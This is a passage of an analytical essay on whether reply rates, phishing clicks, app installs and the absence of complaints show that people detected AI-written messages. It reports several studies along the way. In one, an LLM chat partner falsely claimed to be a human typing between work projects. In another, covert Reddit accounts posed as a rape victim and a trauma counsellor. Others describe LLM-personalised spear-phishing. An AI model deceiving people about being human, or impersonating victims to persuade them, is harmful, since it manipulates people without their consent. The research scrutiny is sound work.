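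The Israeli journalist Ronit Harel (2026) reports in *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט* (roughly, "A bot's email, opened by a bot and answered by a bot") that the companies were in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine, in fields such as software and medical devices. Harel adds that GPT-5 could change only the style and tone and had to keep every fact, name, date and request. The playful versions included imitations of pirates and medieval orators. An email might open with "Ahoy" instead of "Hi", or promise something when the sun rises instead of tomorrow morning.

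The playful rewriting made emails more positive in tone, and the professional rewriting made them less positive. Neither had a direct effect on how many emails recipients opened or answered, or on how quickly they responded.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik measured what recipients did, not what they believed about the author, so the reply rates do not show that nobody noticed. Somebody at a medical device company who gets a message in pirate English from the accounts department will notice something unusual, even if they don't suspect a chatbot. Lazebnik told Harel that now that everybody uses chatbots for email, recipients can tell when a message has been through one.

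Colleagues have good reasons to answer an email even if they notice that a model wrote it. They usually know that the sender exists and have to go on working with them. The request is also genuine, because the model had to leave it unchanged. If a colleague needs the sales figures by Thursday, the recipient has to send them whether or not GPT-5 worded the request. *r*₁ is then nearly equal to *r*₀. If people who noticed replied 95 per cent as often as others, and others replied to 25 per cent of emails, the reply rate would fall by only 1.25 points even if every recipient noticed.

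The experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. With about 5,600 emails in each condition and a reply rate around 25 per cent, the margin of error for comparing two conditions is about 1.6 points either way. This estimate assumes that emails from the same person are independent, so it is only a rough guide. By the same calculation, the experiment had perhaps a one in three chance of missing a gap as large as the one Kreps and Kriner found.

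Lazebnik told Harel about a badly written email he had received from a senior person in industry with whom he works. Lazebnik asked whether the man had looked at it before sending it, and the man admitted that he hadn't, because he had trusted the chatbot to write it well. If Lazebnik asked by replying to the email, his question would have been counted as engagement in a measure of reply rates.

Tone seemed to matter more than the use of AI. When Ben-Zion and Lazebnik compared emails from the same sender, a one-point increase on their positivity scale was associated with 2.05 times the odds that the recipient would open an email and 3.32 times the odds of a reply. According to Harel, recipients answered 14 per cent of the most negative emails and about 33 per cent of the most positive.

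This fits with the absence of a direct effect because GPT-5 changed the tone so little, with the playful rewriting raising positivity by 0.068 points on average. If that figure is on the same scale, the odds of a reply should rise by a factor of 3.32 to the power of 0.068, or about 1.085. A reply rate of 25 per cent would rise to roughly 26.6 per cent, a change about as large as the margin of error.

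The link between tone and replies may not be causal, either. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik assigned the type of rewriting at random, but the senders chose what to write about and to whom. People write more cheerfully to those they get on with, who are also more likely to answer. The finding on opened emails also suggests that the link isn't causal, since recipients normally decide whether to open an email before reading more than its first few words. Harel writes that reply rates plunge when people ask the AI to sound professional, but the experiment found no such drop.

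A recipient who notices that a message was written with AI may reply and still think less of the sender. SciTechDaily's *How AI's Perfect Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* reports on a survey of 1,100 professionals in which managers' AI-assisted emails seemed polished, but frequent use of AI lowered employees' trust in the manager. Those employees will nearly always answer because the email is from their boss, so a manager who judged the emails by the reply rate would miss the loss of trust.

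## What clicks and compliance show in simulated scams

Security researchers often test people with simulated scams. They send fake phishing emails with harmless links and count the clicks, or they have somebody befriend volunteers online and count how many do what the new friend asks. Recent experiments have used LLMs to write the messages, but even when half the recipients click, that does not necessarily mean they took the AI for a person.

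A click only shows that somebody acted on the message. One employee may recognise ChatGPT's style in a conference invitation and still click to see the programme. Another may spot the scam and delete it, but assume that a person wrote it. Judged by click rates, the first employee was deceived and the second was not, although only the first detected the AI.

### A university that tested its own staff

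In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular anti-phishing training. Each employee got one email. The researchers found public information about 4,010 of them by searching for their email addresses. An LLM wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of these people, and a senior security researcher wrote them by hand to another 100, chosen at random. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by an LLM and one by a person.

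| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by an LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0, 24.2, 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. The first rate, for the LLM's personalised emails, is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the first rate is 10.4 per cent.

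That correction is small. A bigger problem with the comparison is that about 86 per cent of the people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they may have different jobs and use email differently. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have such information. Of those whose email arrived, 6.8 per cent clicked on the LLM's version and 4.9 per cent on the human-written one. (The published totals of 6.0 and 4.7 per cent again divide by emails sent.) Among comparable people, then, personalised LLM emails were clicked about 1.5 times as often as the LLM's generic email and 2.1 times as often as the human-written one. Both ratios are lower than the researchers' headline figure, which is that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

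The gap between 24.2 and 10.4 per cent could mean that staff noticed the LLM's writing. The simplest assumption from the experiment on state legislators is that people who detect AI never act on the message and everyone else treats AI and human messages alike. Under that assumption, the gap implies that 57 per cent of staff detected the AI in the personalised emails. The same calculation gives 9 per cent for the generic emails.

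Neither figure is believable as a detection rate, because the emails differed in many ways besides who wrote them. One expert wrote all the hand-personalised emails. The generic email written by a human asked people to reset a password, while the LLM's generic email invited them to a survey about communication at the university. Czybik and colleagues think the main weakness of the LLM's personalised emails was poor information about the recipients. People can ignore an invitation unrelated to their work without wondering who wrote it.

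The employees with the most information online clicked least, at 6.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for those with little and 12.1 per cent for those with a moderate amount. They may have spotted mistakes about themselves, or they may be senior people who get so many invitations that they ignore most of them. Either would lower the click rate, so the rate can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

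### What the warning did to the clicks

A week before the first phishing emails, every employee got a message about the training, with links to material on spotting phishing. It told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails then went out over two weeks.

This warning probably reduced clicks. In a field experiment cited by Czybik and colleagues, Baillon and colleagues found that people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. The warning also made it even harder to tell why someone hadn't clicked. An employee who thought an email sounded like ChatGPT might have taken this as a sign of phishing and deleted it, as instructed. An employee who disliked the sender's address might have done the same, and one who was on holiday for those two weeks would not have clicked either.

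Only people who clicked saw the page that explained the exercise and linked to a short survey. Of the 498 people who clicked on any of the four kinds of email, 19 completed the survey. Czybik and colleagues report that most of these 19 found the LLM's emails plausible, and sensibly treat this as a description of a few people's impressions.

A much higher response rate would not have solved the problem, because people who found an email implausible mostly had no chance to say so. Of the employees who received a personalised LLM email, 2,847 did not click. If 2,000 of them had recognised it as AI-written, the survey link would still have reached only the 330 who clicked, and the ratings would have been just as good.

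Not everyone who clicked was convinced, either. Among those who clicked on personalised LLM emails, 19 people, some of whom did not finish the survey, rated how far they agreed that they had suspected something was wrong. Their average was 3.63 out of 5, so on the whole they leaned towards agreeing. Their strongest motive for clicking was curiosity, which averaged 4.00, and some may have opened the link because the email seemed odd. But they had just learned that they had failed a phishing test, and some may have overstated their suspicion to avoid embarrassment.

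None of the questions was about AI. A clicker who reported suspecting something could have meant the sender, the link, the timing or the prose. People who deleted the email got no questions. A survey link would have reached them if it had been included in the message that the university sent to everyone a week after the last phishing email to say that the exercise was over.

### Recruits who expected marketing emails

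Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, got much higher click rates from 101 people recruited around universities. A control email adapted from ordinary spam had a click rate of 12 per cent. The rate was 54 per cent for an email written by human experts, 54 per cent for emails an LLM produced with no human help, and 56 per cent for LLM emails that the researchers could correct before sending. The journal version is *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

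The participants expected emails. They had signed up for a five-dollar gift card or donation and had given their university and field of study. Heiding and colleagues said they would use this information to send targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. Participants had therefore agreed to receive emails about their own field. Someone who realised that software had written the email had little reason not to click, since marketing is often automated and a university study is presumably safe.

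This may partly explain why 54 per cent clicked here but only about 10 per cent did in Braunschweig, where staff had been told to delete anything suspicious. The two experiments also used different models and different people, so we can't say how much of the gap came from what people had been told. Still, a click rate that varies fivefold between two studies of personalised LLM emails is a poor guide to how human the emails seemed.

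The comparison between the human and AI emails is also uneven. Everyone in the human arm got the same invitation for students from any field to join research projects, while the LLM's emails referred to each recipient's work and interests. Equal click rates therefore don't show that the LLM wrote as well as the experts. The personal details may have attracted enough extra clicks to make up for weaker writing, or for clicks lost to people who noticed the AI.

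The arms were also small. In the fully automated arm, 14 of 26 people clicked, a rate of 54 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 71 per cent. In the human arm, a formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 emails extended the link over the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference could be chance, but without the mistake the experts' click rate might have been closer to 38 per cent than to 54.

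Only one participant mentioned the faulty link when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed suspicious. The others may not have seen it, or may have seen it but did not find it suspicious.

### When not clicking counts as detection

Heiding and colleagues count not clicking as detection in a chart that compares people to phishing-detection software. In the fully automated arm, 12 of the 26 people did not click, so their detection rate by this measure was 46 per cent.

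Many of the people who did not click may never have seen the email. Only 60 of the 101 recruits showed any activity after signing up, which Heiding and colleagues define as clicking or claiming the gift card or donation within a week. The four click rates correspond to 44 clicks in all, so 57 people didn't click, and 41 of them showed no activity.

Excluding these 41 people would raise the overall click rate from 44 to 73 per cent. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some recruits do not check their email regularly, so the true rates could be higher than the published ones. But the 41 would also include any recruit who recognised the email as a scam, decided that the whole study was dubious and never claimed the gift card, so excluding them could remove people who noticed.

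Heiding and colleagues asked people who had not clicked for their reasons, which is an advantage over the Braunschweig survey. However, people who clicked got the questions immediately, because the link led to them, while the others got them about a week after the email. By then, someone who had quickly deleted the email may have forgotten why.

The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, whose address used a domain the researchers had set up. About 40 per cent of those who answered in the two AI arms said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the human arm and none in the control arm. The novelist Robin Sloan, however, sees such details as a sign of automation. Details that reassured students in 2024 may put off somebody who has since received dozens of such emails.

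All of these answers are about whether the email was genuine. The researchers asked what had seemed suspicious or legitimate, so a recruit who thought an LLM had written a legitimate invitation had no particular reason to mention the LLM.

### A week of chat with a person and an LLM

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated a slower scam, in which someone befriends a victim online for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. They told volunteers, most of them from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. One was a university employee and the other was an LLM with a human name and life story. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI.

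On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the week, ten (46 per cent) installed it for the LLM and four (18 per cent) for the human partner.

The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the LLM a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The statistical significance of the difference in installs depends on how many people installed both apps. The difference is significant if all four people who installed the puzzle app also installed the productivity app (p = 0.03), but not if nobody installed both (p = 0.18).

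Volunteers also didn't have to believe their partner was human to install an app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the request had a university's backing. A volunteer who had worked out that one partner was a program could still have installed a free app from an ordinary app store to be helpful.

The volunteers also gave the LLM higher scores on questionnaires about trust and connection, and most of them sent it far more messages than they sent the human partner. This is good evidence that they enjoyed its company, but it doesn't show that they thought it was human. One statement they rated was that they could talk freely to the partner, knowing that the partner would want to listen, and plenty of people might agree with that about ChatGPT while knowing it is a program.

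### Doubts that passed

The volunteers' comments are better evidence about detection than the number of apps they installed. Some told Gressel and colleagues that they had briefly doubted whether the LLM was a person, usually because it seemed to know so much. One found the answers suspiciously nice and caring, and asked their chat partner whether he was using AI to write them. The LLM replied that it was typing in between work projects. The volunteer believed it, and wrote after the experiment, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

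Nearly all the volunteers who had doubts decided they were talking to a person. The LLM sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. Friends also forget things, and people who have a friendly conversation every day have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

These comments show that people became suspicious without being prompted, and in one case said so. A measure of compliance could easily have counted them as fooled throughout. The comments also show that suspicion can disappear.

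Gressel and colleagues don't say how many volunteers had doubts, so we can't tell from the comments how common doubt was. The volunteers' memories may also have changed after they learned the truth. Some could have remembered a passing thought as a real suspicion, while others could have forgotten a suspicion they had dismissed. A questionnaire before the chats asked which AI assistants they used, which may have helped suggest the idea of AI to them.

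### Twenty out of 22, in hindsight

After the week ended, Gressel and colleagues told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers find this paradoxical, given how much the volunteers had trusted the LLM. They think the most plausible explanation is hindsight, in which volunteers who now knew about the AI reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away.

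The question was also much easier than the one the volunteers had faced during the week, because they now knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two. The announcement also included a hint that the AI was "designed to build trust". Anyone who had found one partner warm and the other a little distant could have answered correctly from that hint alone.

For a choice between two candidates, the measure of sensitivity d′ is calculated slightly differently from before:

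d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

With 20 of 22 correct, d′ is about 1.9. Participants in Yan and colleagues' ten-minute group chats, who judged each teammate separately, had a d′ of only 0.12. The hint and the small sample make 1.9 a generous estimate, but a week of messages seems to have given the volunteers plenty of evidence once they knew what to look for. They may have been quite able to tell the LLM from a person but seldom thought to try.

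Afterwards, the researchers told the volunteers which partner was the AI and asked how strongly they agreed that they had been convinced it was human. This question comes closest to measuring what the volunteers had believed, although they already knew the truth when they answered. Gressel and colleagues do not report the results.

### What the ten withdrawals could hide

Thirty-two people began the week of chats and ten left before the end. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to "time commitment or interest" and describe the reasons as unrelated to the study. That may be true of someone who had to study for an exam, but others may have lost interest because their chat partner seemed fake, or said they lacked time to be polite.

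A recipient who suspects an email can ignore it. These volunteers had to talk to both partners every day to qualify for a small payment, so they could stop only by leaving the study. Dropout can therefore exclude suspicious people from the results, just as not replying does in an email campaign. The 22 who remained had been willing to spend at least an hour and three-quarters with the LLM.

If all ten left because they recognised the LLM, then at least 31 per cent of the people who began the study detected it. If none did, the withdrawals were unrelated to detection. The withdrawals also make the compliance rates uncertain, because ten people are a large share of a study of 32. The LLM's rate of 46 per cent would fall to 31 if all ten were counted as refusing and rise to 63 if all were counted as agreeing. The human partner's rate could be anywhere from 13 to 44 per cent. The true rates are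 probably somewhere between these extremes.

The researchers logged every chat, so they could read what was said before each withdrawal, except where the volunteer had asked them to delete the data. A volunteer who asked the LLM whether it was a bot and dropped out the next day would probably have detected it. A count of all the volunteers who asked that question, including those who left, would be more useful than a few quotations from those who stayed.

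### Who could have told the researchers about AI

The three experiments differ most in whom the researchers questioned and what they asked.

| Study | People questioned about suspicion | When | Asked about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Only people who clicked | After a page had told them about the exercise | No |
| Heiding and colleagues | People who clicked and people who didn't | At once after a click, otherwise about a week later | No |
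| Gressel and colleagues | Only people who finished the week | After learning that one partner was an AI | Yes |

Czybik and colleagues had by far the most participants, but their experiment provides the least information about detection because they didn't ask about AI or question anyone who had deleted the email. Heiding and colleagues questioned the right people and could have learned something about detection by adding one question. Gressel and colleagues conclude that current LLMs "can convincingly masquerade as humans" in long exchanges. The volunteers who had doubts and were then reassured support this conclusion for some people, but the compliance rate adds very little evidence.

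None of the three can show how often people wrongly suspect a human writer. Gressel and colleagues could have asked volunteers, before revealing anything, whether they had ever wondered if either partner was an AI. Two volunteers picked the employee as the AI in the forced choice at the end, but by then they knew they had to pick one of the partners.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models might well get more clicks. That would be bad news for a university's security office even if recipients thought ChatGPT had written the emails, because a stolen password does the same damage either way.

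## What complaints and accusations of AI writing show

A complaint such as "a chatbot wrote this" shows directly that the recipient suspects AI, which a click does not. But people who reason only from the suspicions they know about reach opposite conclusions. A sender who has never received such a complaint concludes that nobody noticed, while a recipient who has made several, and was right about most of them, concludes that they can always tell.

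### A forum where nobody objected

Researchers at the University of Zurich drew the sender's conclusion from an experiment on Reddit. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The researchers didn't tell the members or the volunteer moderators about the experiment.

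*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft paper, describes the method. A program randomly assigned each new post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the LLMs saw only the post. In the personalised arm, another LLM first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third arm used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had further trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like the forum's successful members. For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies, an LLM judge chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it after at least ten minutes.

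The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. Posters gave deltas to 18 per cent of the personalised comments, 17 per cent of the generic ones and 9 per cent of those from the third arm, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary human comments.

The researchers add that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They took this to confirm that people have trouble telling AI writing from human writing. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* went further, saying that no users had questioned the comments or suspected that they weren't human. But the researchers could see only what users wrote, and they don't explain how they searched it.

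The deltas don't settle whether posters recognised AI writing, because posters award them for convincing arguments. Somebody can find an argument convincing while suspecting that ChatGPT wrote it. If posters had awarded deltas to comments for seeming human, the model trained on members' own comments should have done best. It did worst, although it may have argued less well.

### What the moderators found out

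The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them, and told the members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the moderators' statement, in which they called the experiment unauthorised and listed some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

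The university at first defended the project. It told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the claim about users' concerns remains one sentence in a short draft.

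Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had noticed an account that was active in the same discussions as he was. He told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that this was before he joined the team. He first took the account for part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but its comments made no sense as propaganda. He decided it was a bot and did not report it, which he now regrets.

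This is one person's memory, and he described it after the researchers had named their accounts, so hindsight may have made it clearer. If it is accurate, PC Gamer's version would be false, but the researchers' sentence may still be true because MacGregor kept his suspicion to himself.

Reddit had also hidden many of the accounts from its users. MacGregor recalls that the researchers created about 31 accounts and that 13 got past Reddit's filters. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts and analyse an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. These figures are hard to reconcile, but if some of the comments came from hidden accounts, members could not have read those comments or complained about them.

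Some of the posters may also have been bots, which could award deltas but would be unlikely to complain about AI. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts, and suggests that it may partly have tested how well LLMs persuade other LLMs.

### One comment at a time

Someone who read many of the comments could have noticed a pattern. Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM to classify the argumentative moves in the archive and found that about 93 per cent of the comments disagreed with the poster, corrected them or challenged their premises. Three-quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65 per cent to personal experience. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human comments make no claim to authority. Those studies looked at other discussions, so the comparison is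 rough, but the gap is large.

A typical poster couldn't have seen this pattern. The archive's 1,532 comments, with a median length of 226 words, are spread over 1,515 discussions, so nearly every poster got just one. One well-argued comment that cites a report and mentions the writer's job is not unusual. The pattern would have been easier to see on an account's profile, which held an average of 46 such comments. MacGregor had come across the same account in several discussions, which may be why he noticed and others didn't. Like the typical poster, someone who gets a single cold email has only one message to judge from.

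### Reasons to keep quiet

A member who did suspect AI had reasons not to say so in public. Direct replies to a post on r/ChangeMyView must challenge the poster's view, so a member can accuse another commenter only in a reply to that person. It is also hard to call somebody a bot civilly, and MacGregor describes the forum as one of the few places online that enforce civility. Its moderators remove comments that break the rules.

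The ban on undisclosed AI comments may also have made complaints less visible, because a member who suspects a violation can report the comment to a queue that only the moderators see. The Zurich researchers' comments could have been reported a hundred times without the researchers knowing. The moderators might not have acted on those reports. They had recruited MacGregor because the queue was getting too long, and the researchers' accounts contributed about 14 of the tens of thousands of comments the forum gets each day.

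The invented identities made an accusation riskier still. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment in which an account posed as a man who was sexually abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. A reader who said the comment sounded like ChatGPT would have risked saying so to a real victim. About 43 per cent of the comments in Jaidka and Ahmed's archive claimed some identity in the first person, though most of these claims were less painful.

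Other people may have suspected so many comments that they didn't bother to accuse any. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article called Reddit "basically 95% bots". Anyone who believes that would suspect all of the Zurich comments and nearly all of the human ones, and would have no particular reason to say so under any one of them.

### How many detectors the silence could hide

Suppose that the researchers are right and none of the 1,061 posters publicly mentioned AI. If each poster had the same small chance *c* of complaining, the chance that nobody complained is:

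(1 − *c*)^1,061

The chance of seeing no complaints among 1,061 posters falls to 5 per cent when the true complaint rate, *c*, is about 3/1,061, or 0.28 per cent. So we can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 350 posters would complain. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, by which an event that hasn't occurred in *n* cases probably has a true rate below 3/*n*.

But *c* is the share of posters who detect the AI multiplied by the share of those who say so where the researchers can see it. Dividing 0.28 per cent by the second share gives the upper limit on the share of posters who detected the AI.

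| Detectors who complain publicly | Highest plausible share of posters who detected the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.28% or less | 100% |

Silence from a thousand posters is strong evidence that almost nobody noticed if half of those who notice speak up, but if only 1 in 100 does, more than a quarter of the posters could have noticed. This calculation leaves out people who read the discussions but didn't start them. There were many more of them, but they had less reason to get involved, so including them would mean guessing a separate rate at which they speak up.

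A sender with a smaller campaign learns much less. With 100 readers and no complaints, the limit on *c* is 3 per cent. If 1 in 20 readers who detect the AI would complain, up to 60 of the 100 could have detected it.

### A recipient who knew

To choose a row of the table, we need to know how many people object in a group that definitely knows an AI wrote to them. The AI Village project came close to providing this in December 2025, after telling its AI agents to do random acts of kindness.

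On Christmas Day one of the agents sent Rob Pike a six-paragraph thank-you, openly signed by an AI. Willison documents Pike's response on the social network Bluesky. Pike attacked the people behind such systems for the money and equipment they use up and the harm he thinks they do to society, while their machines thank him for "striving for simpler software". He wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been this angry.

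Pike's post shows how a recipient may react to knowing that AI wrote a message. It can't show whether he would have detected this himself, because the AI authorship was stated in the email. If the same six paragraphs had arrived under a young programmer's name, Pike might have recognised the style at once, or he might have been touched.

The agent had meanwhile logged the act of kindness as complete. Gmail had confirmed that the message was sent, and the sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. After the backlash, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith and his colleagues told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith said people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted. He said the team should probably have made the change earlier, when the agents were emailing organisations as part of a project on poverty, but hadn't really grappled with the problem until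 the complaints came.

We know of complaints from three of the hundreds of recipients: Pike, Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov. If there were 300 emails, 1 in 100 led to a known complaint. Pike's email and the one GPT-5.2 sent to an educational charity each had the sending model's name in the address and the signature, so most people who opened one of these emails probably knew that a model had written it.

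That figure is only a rough guide. Some of the emails probably went unread, which makes the complaint rate look too low. A recipient less famous than Pike could also have complained to a small number of followers without anyone connected with the project finding out. The email to the charity also said that no reply was needed.

If 1 per cent of people who detect AI writing complain about it, up to 28 per cent of the posters on r/ChangeMyView could have detected the AI. If 5 per cent complain, the limit is about 6 per cent of posters. Members of a debating forum are probably more willing to object than a programmer who has just received a compliment, although the forum's rules and the invented victims would have discouraged some of them. The lack of complaints is therefore some evidence that detection was uncommon there, but it would be stronger if somebody had measured how often members who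 recognise AI writing say so.

### "I can always tell"

MacGregor identified one of the researchers' accounts. He may have read comments from several of the others without suspecting them, and if so, he could not have known until the researchers gave the moderators the list of accounts. Most people who receive AI-written messages never get such a list.

Suppose someone receives 100 messages, 40 written by LLMs and 60 by people. The reader correctly flags 20 of the LLM messages and wrongly flags 3 of the human ones.

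| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags it as AI | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Reader takes it for human | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The reader was right in 20 of their 23 accusations (87 per cent), so they understandably feel like an expert. But they missed half of the AI messages, and an LLM wrote 26 per cent of the messages they accepted as human.

The reader can check the first row of the table by asking senders whether they used ChatGPT, and some will admit it. If one of the three wrongly accused people denies it, the reader may not believe them, and the record then looks even better than 87 per cent. Nobody tells the reader that a message they enjoyed and took for human was written by AI. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same difficulty when only patients with a positive result are given the definitive examination, because they can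 count the false alarms but not the missed cases.

In an extreme case, a reader might flag a message only when the sender has left in a line such as "Here is a warmer version of your email". That reader might flag 5 of the 40 AI messages and no human ones. Every accusation would be right, but the reader would miss the other 35 AI messages.

The reader is also likely to misjudge how common AI writing is. If they flag 23 of the 100 messages, they will think that about a quarter of their mail is AI-written, when the true share is 40 per cent. If a better model then comes out and the reader catches only 10 of the 40, with the same 3 false alarms, they will flag 13 messages instead of 23. They will think AI writing has become less common, although its share is still 40 per cent.

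The reader could correct this by asking the senders of messages that seemed human whether they used an LLM. If the reader picked 20 of the 77 at random and all the senders answered honestly, about five would say yes. Few people will do this, because it means asking 15 people who wrote their own messages whether an LLM wrote them.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

The Amazon reviewers who accused authors of using AI also had no record of which books AI had written. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia took about ten titles from each of eight Amazon bestseller lists and collected their most prominent one- to three-star reviews. An LLM scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. It flagged 38 of the 863 reviews (4.4 per cent), which Dibia then checked.

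Two of the 38 were not about AI. One was from November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Its writer suspected that the book's author had not written it personally, which in 2018 meant that a ghostwriter had.

Eight of the other 36 reviewers, the largest group, mainly pointed to the style of the prose, such as its dashes and three-part sentences. Seven thought the content shallow, four complained of bad writing and two of factual errors. Seven gave no reason. Only seven relied mainly on evidence about how the book was made. Four of these had seen what looked like AI output on the page, such as odd details in a colouring book's pictures, and three doubted that the author existed. The last reviewer knew the author's earlier work and thought this book didn't sound like her, which a human ghostwriter would explain just as well.

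People have always made most of these complaints about bad books. One reader of a guide to a computer security exam called it "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". The reviewers who took bad grammar as a sign of AI also did the opposite of Russell and colleagues' experts, who suspected AI when the grammar was too correct.

The accusers were angrier than other critics, with 68 per cent giving one star compared with 50 per cent of the rest. But the study has no information on whether they used LLMs or were any good at recognising LLM prose, so Dibia can't say whether a given accusation came from a reader who recognised AI text or from one who was annoyed and guessed.

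A few of the accusations were certainly wrong. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book published in 2018, and another wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both books came from Amazon's lists on AI and machine learning.

The two AI lists other than the one for generative AI had 230 critical reviews. Going by Dibia's totals, 73 of them were about books published before 2023, and 2 of those (2.7 per cent) accused the book of being AI-written. Of the 157 reviews of newer books, 5 (3.2 per cent) did so. On these two lists, readers accused books that could hardly contain ChatGPT's writing about as often as books that could. Seven accusations are too few to prove much. But some reviews of the older books may have been written before anybody had heard of ChatGPT, in which case the rate of false accusations in later reviews of those books is higher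 than 2.7 per cent.

In the list for generative AI, about a third of the critical reviews accused the book of containing AI writing, but all 13 accusations were about three titles. Some of those reviewers may well have been right, though they may not have needed any skill, since a guide to making money with ChatGPT would probably include some of its answers. Accusations also seem to depend on the book's subject. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13 per cent also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4 per cent if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Some of that gap may exist because books about AI contain more AI text.

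Dibia gives more weight to accusations when several reviewers make them about the same book and cite concrete evidence. Eight books had at least two accusers, and for four of these, somebody had cited evidence such as a non-existent author. This is a sensible way to rank suspicions, but Amazon reviewers can read one another's reviews. Somebody who has seen "ChatGPT wrote this" in the top review may then find signs of it in the book, so three accusations may be weaker evidence than three independent judgements.

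A researcher can't separate recognition from misattribution without knowing which of the books contain AI text, and detection software can't establish that. Dibia cites a study in which leading detectors flagged 97 per cent of the literary prose that a model wrote when simply asked to, but only 3 per cent of the prose from a model trained further on a particular author's books. If the software and a reader disagree about a book, either could be wrong.

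The reviews also can't show how many AI-written books escaped notice. The 825 reviews the LLM did not flag correspond to the 77 messages the reader in the example thought a person had written, and an unknown share of those reviews may be about AI-written books. Other readers may have suspected AI but returned the book without reviewing it, or given it four stars because the recipes worked.

Sales don't reveal the suspicion either. The books that drew accusations had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, slightly better than the 7 for the others. But every book was a bestseller when Dibia collected the reviews, so the sample would have excluded any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion of AI.

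## Field designs that count recipients who stay silent

Researchers can count the recipients who suspect AI wrote a message and say nothing, but they need more data than the sender's inbox provides. The methods range from simple arithmetic to telephoning people who never replied, and each depends on assumptions that may be false.

### What the replies allow without assumptions

If a researcher asked all 66 repliers in the campaign with 1,000 readers and found that 6 of them (9 per cent) had noticed the AI, the researcher would still know nothing about the 934 readers who didn't reply. The share of all readers who noticed could be anywhere from 0.6 per cent (6 readers), if none of those 934 noticed, to 94 per cent (940 readers), if all of them did.

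With *r* for the share of readers who reply and *n* for the share of repliers who noticed, the calculation is:

*r* × *n* ≤ detection rate ≤ *r* × *n* + (1 − *r*)

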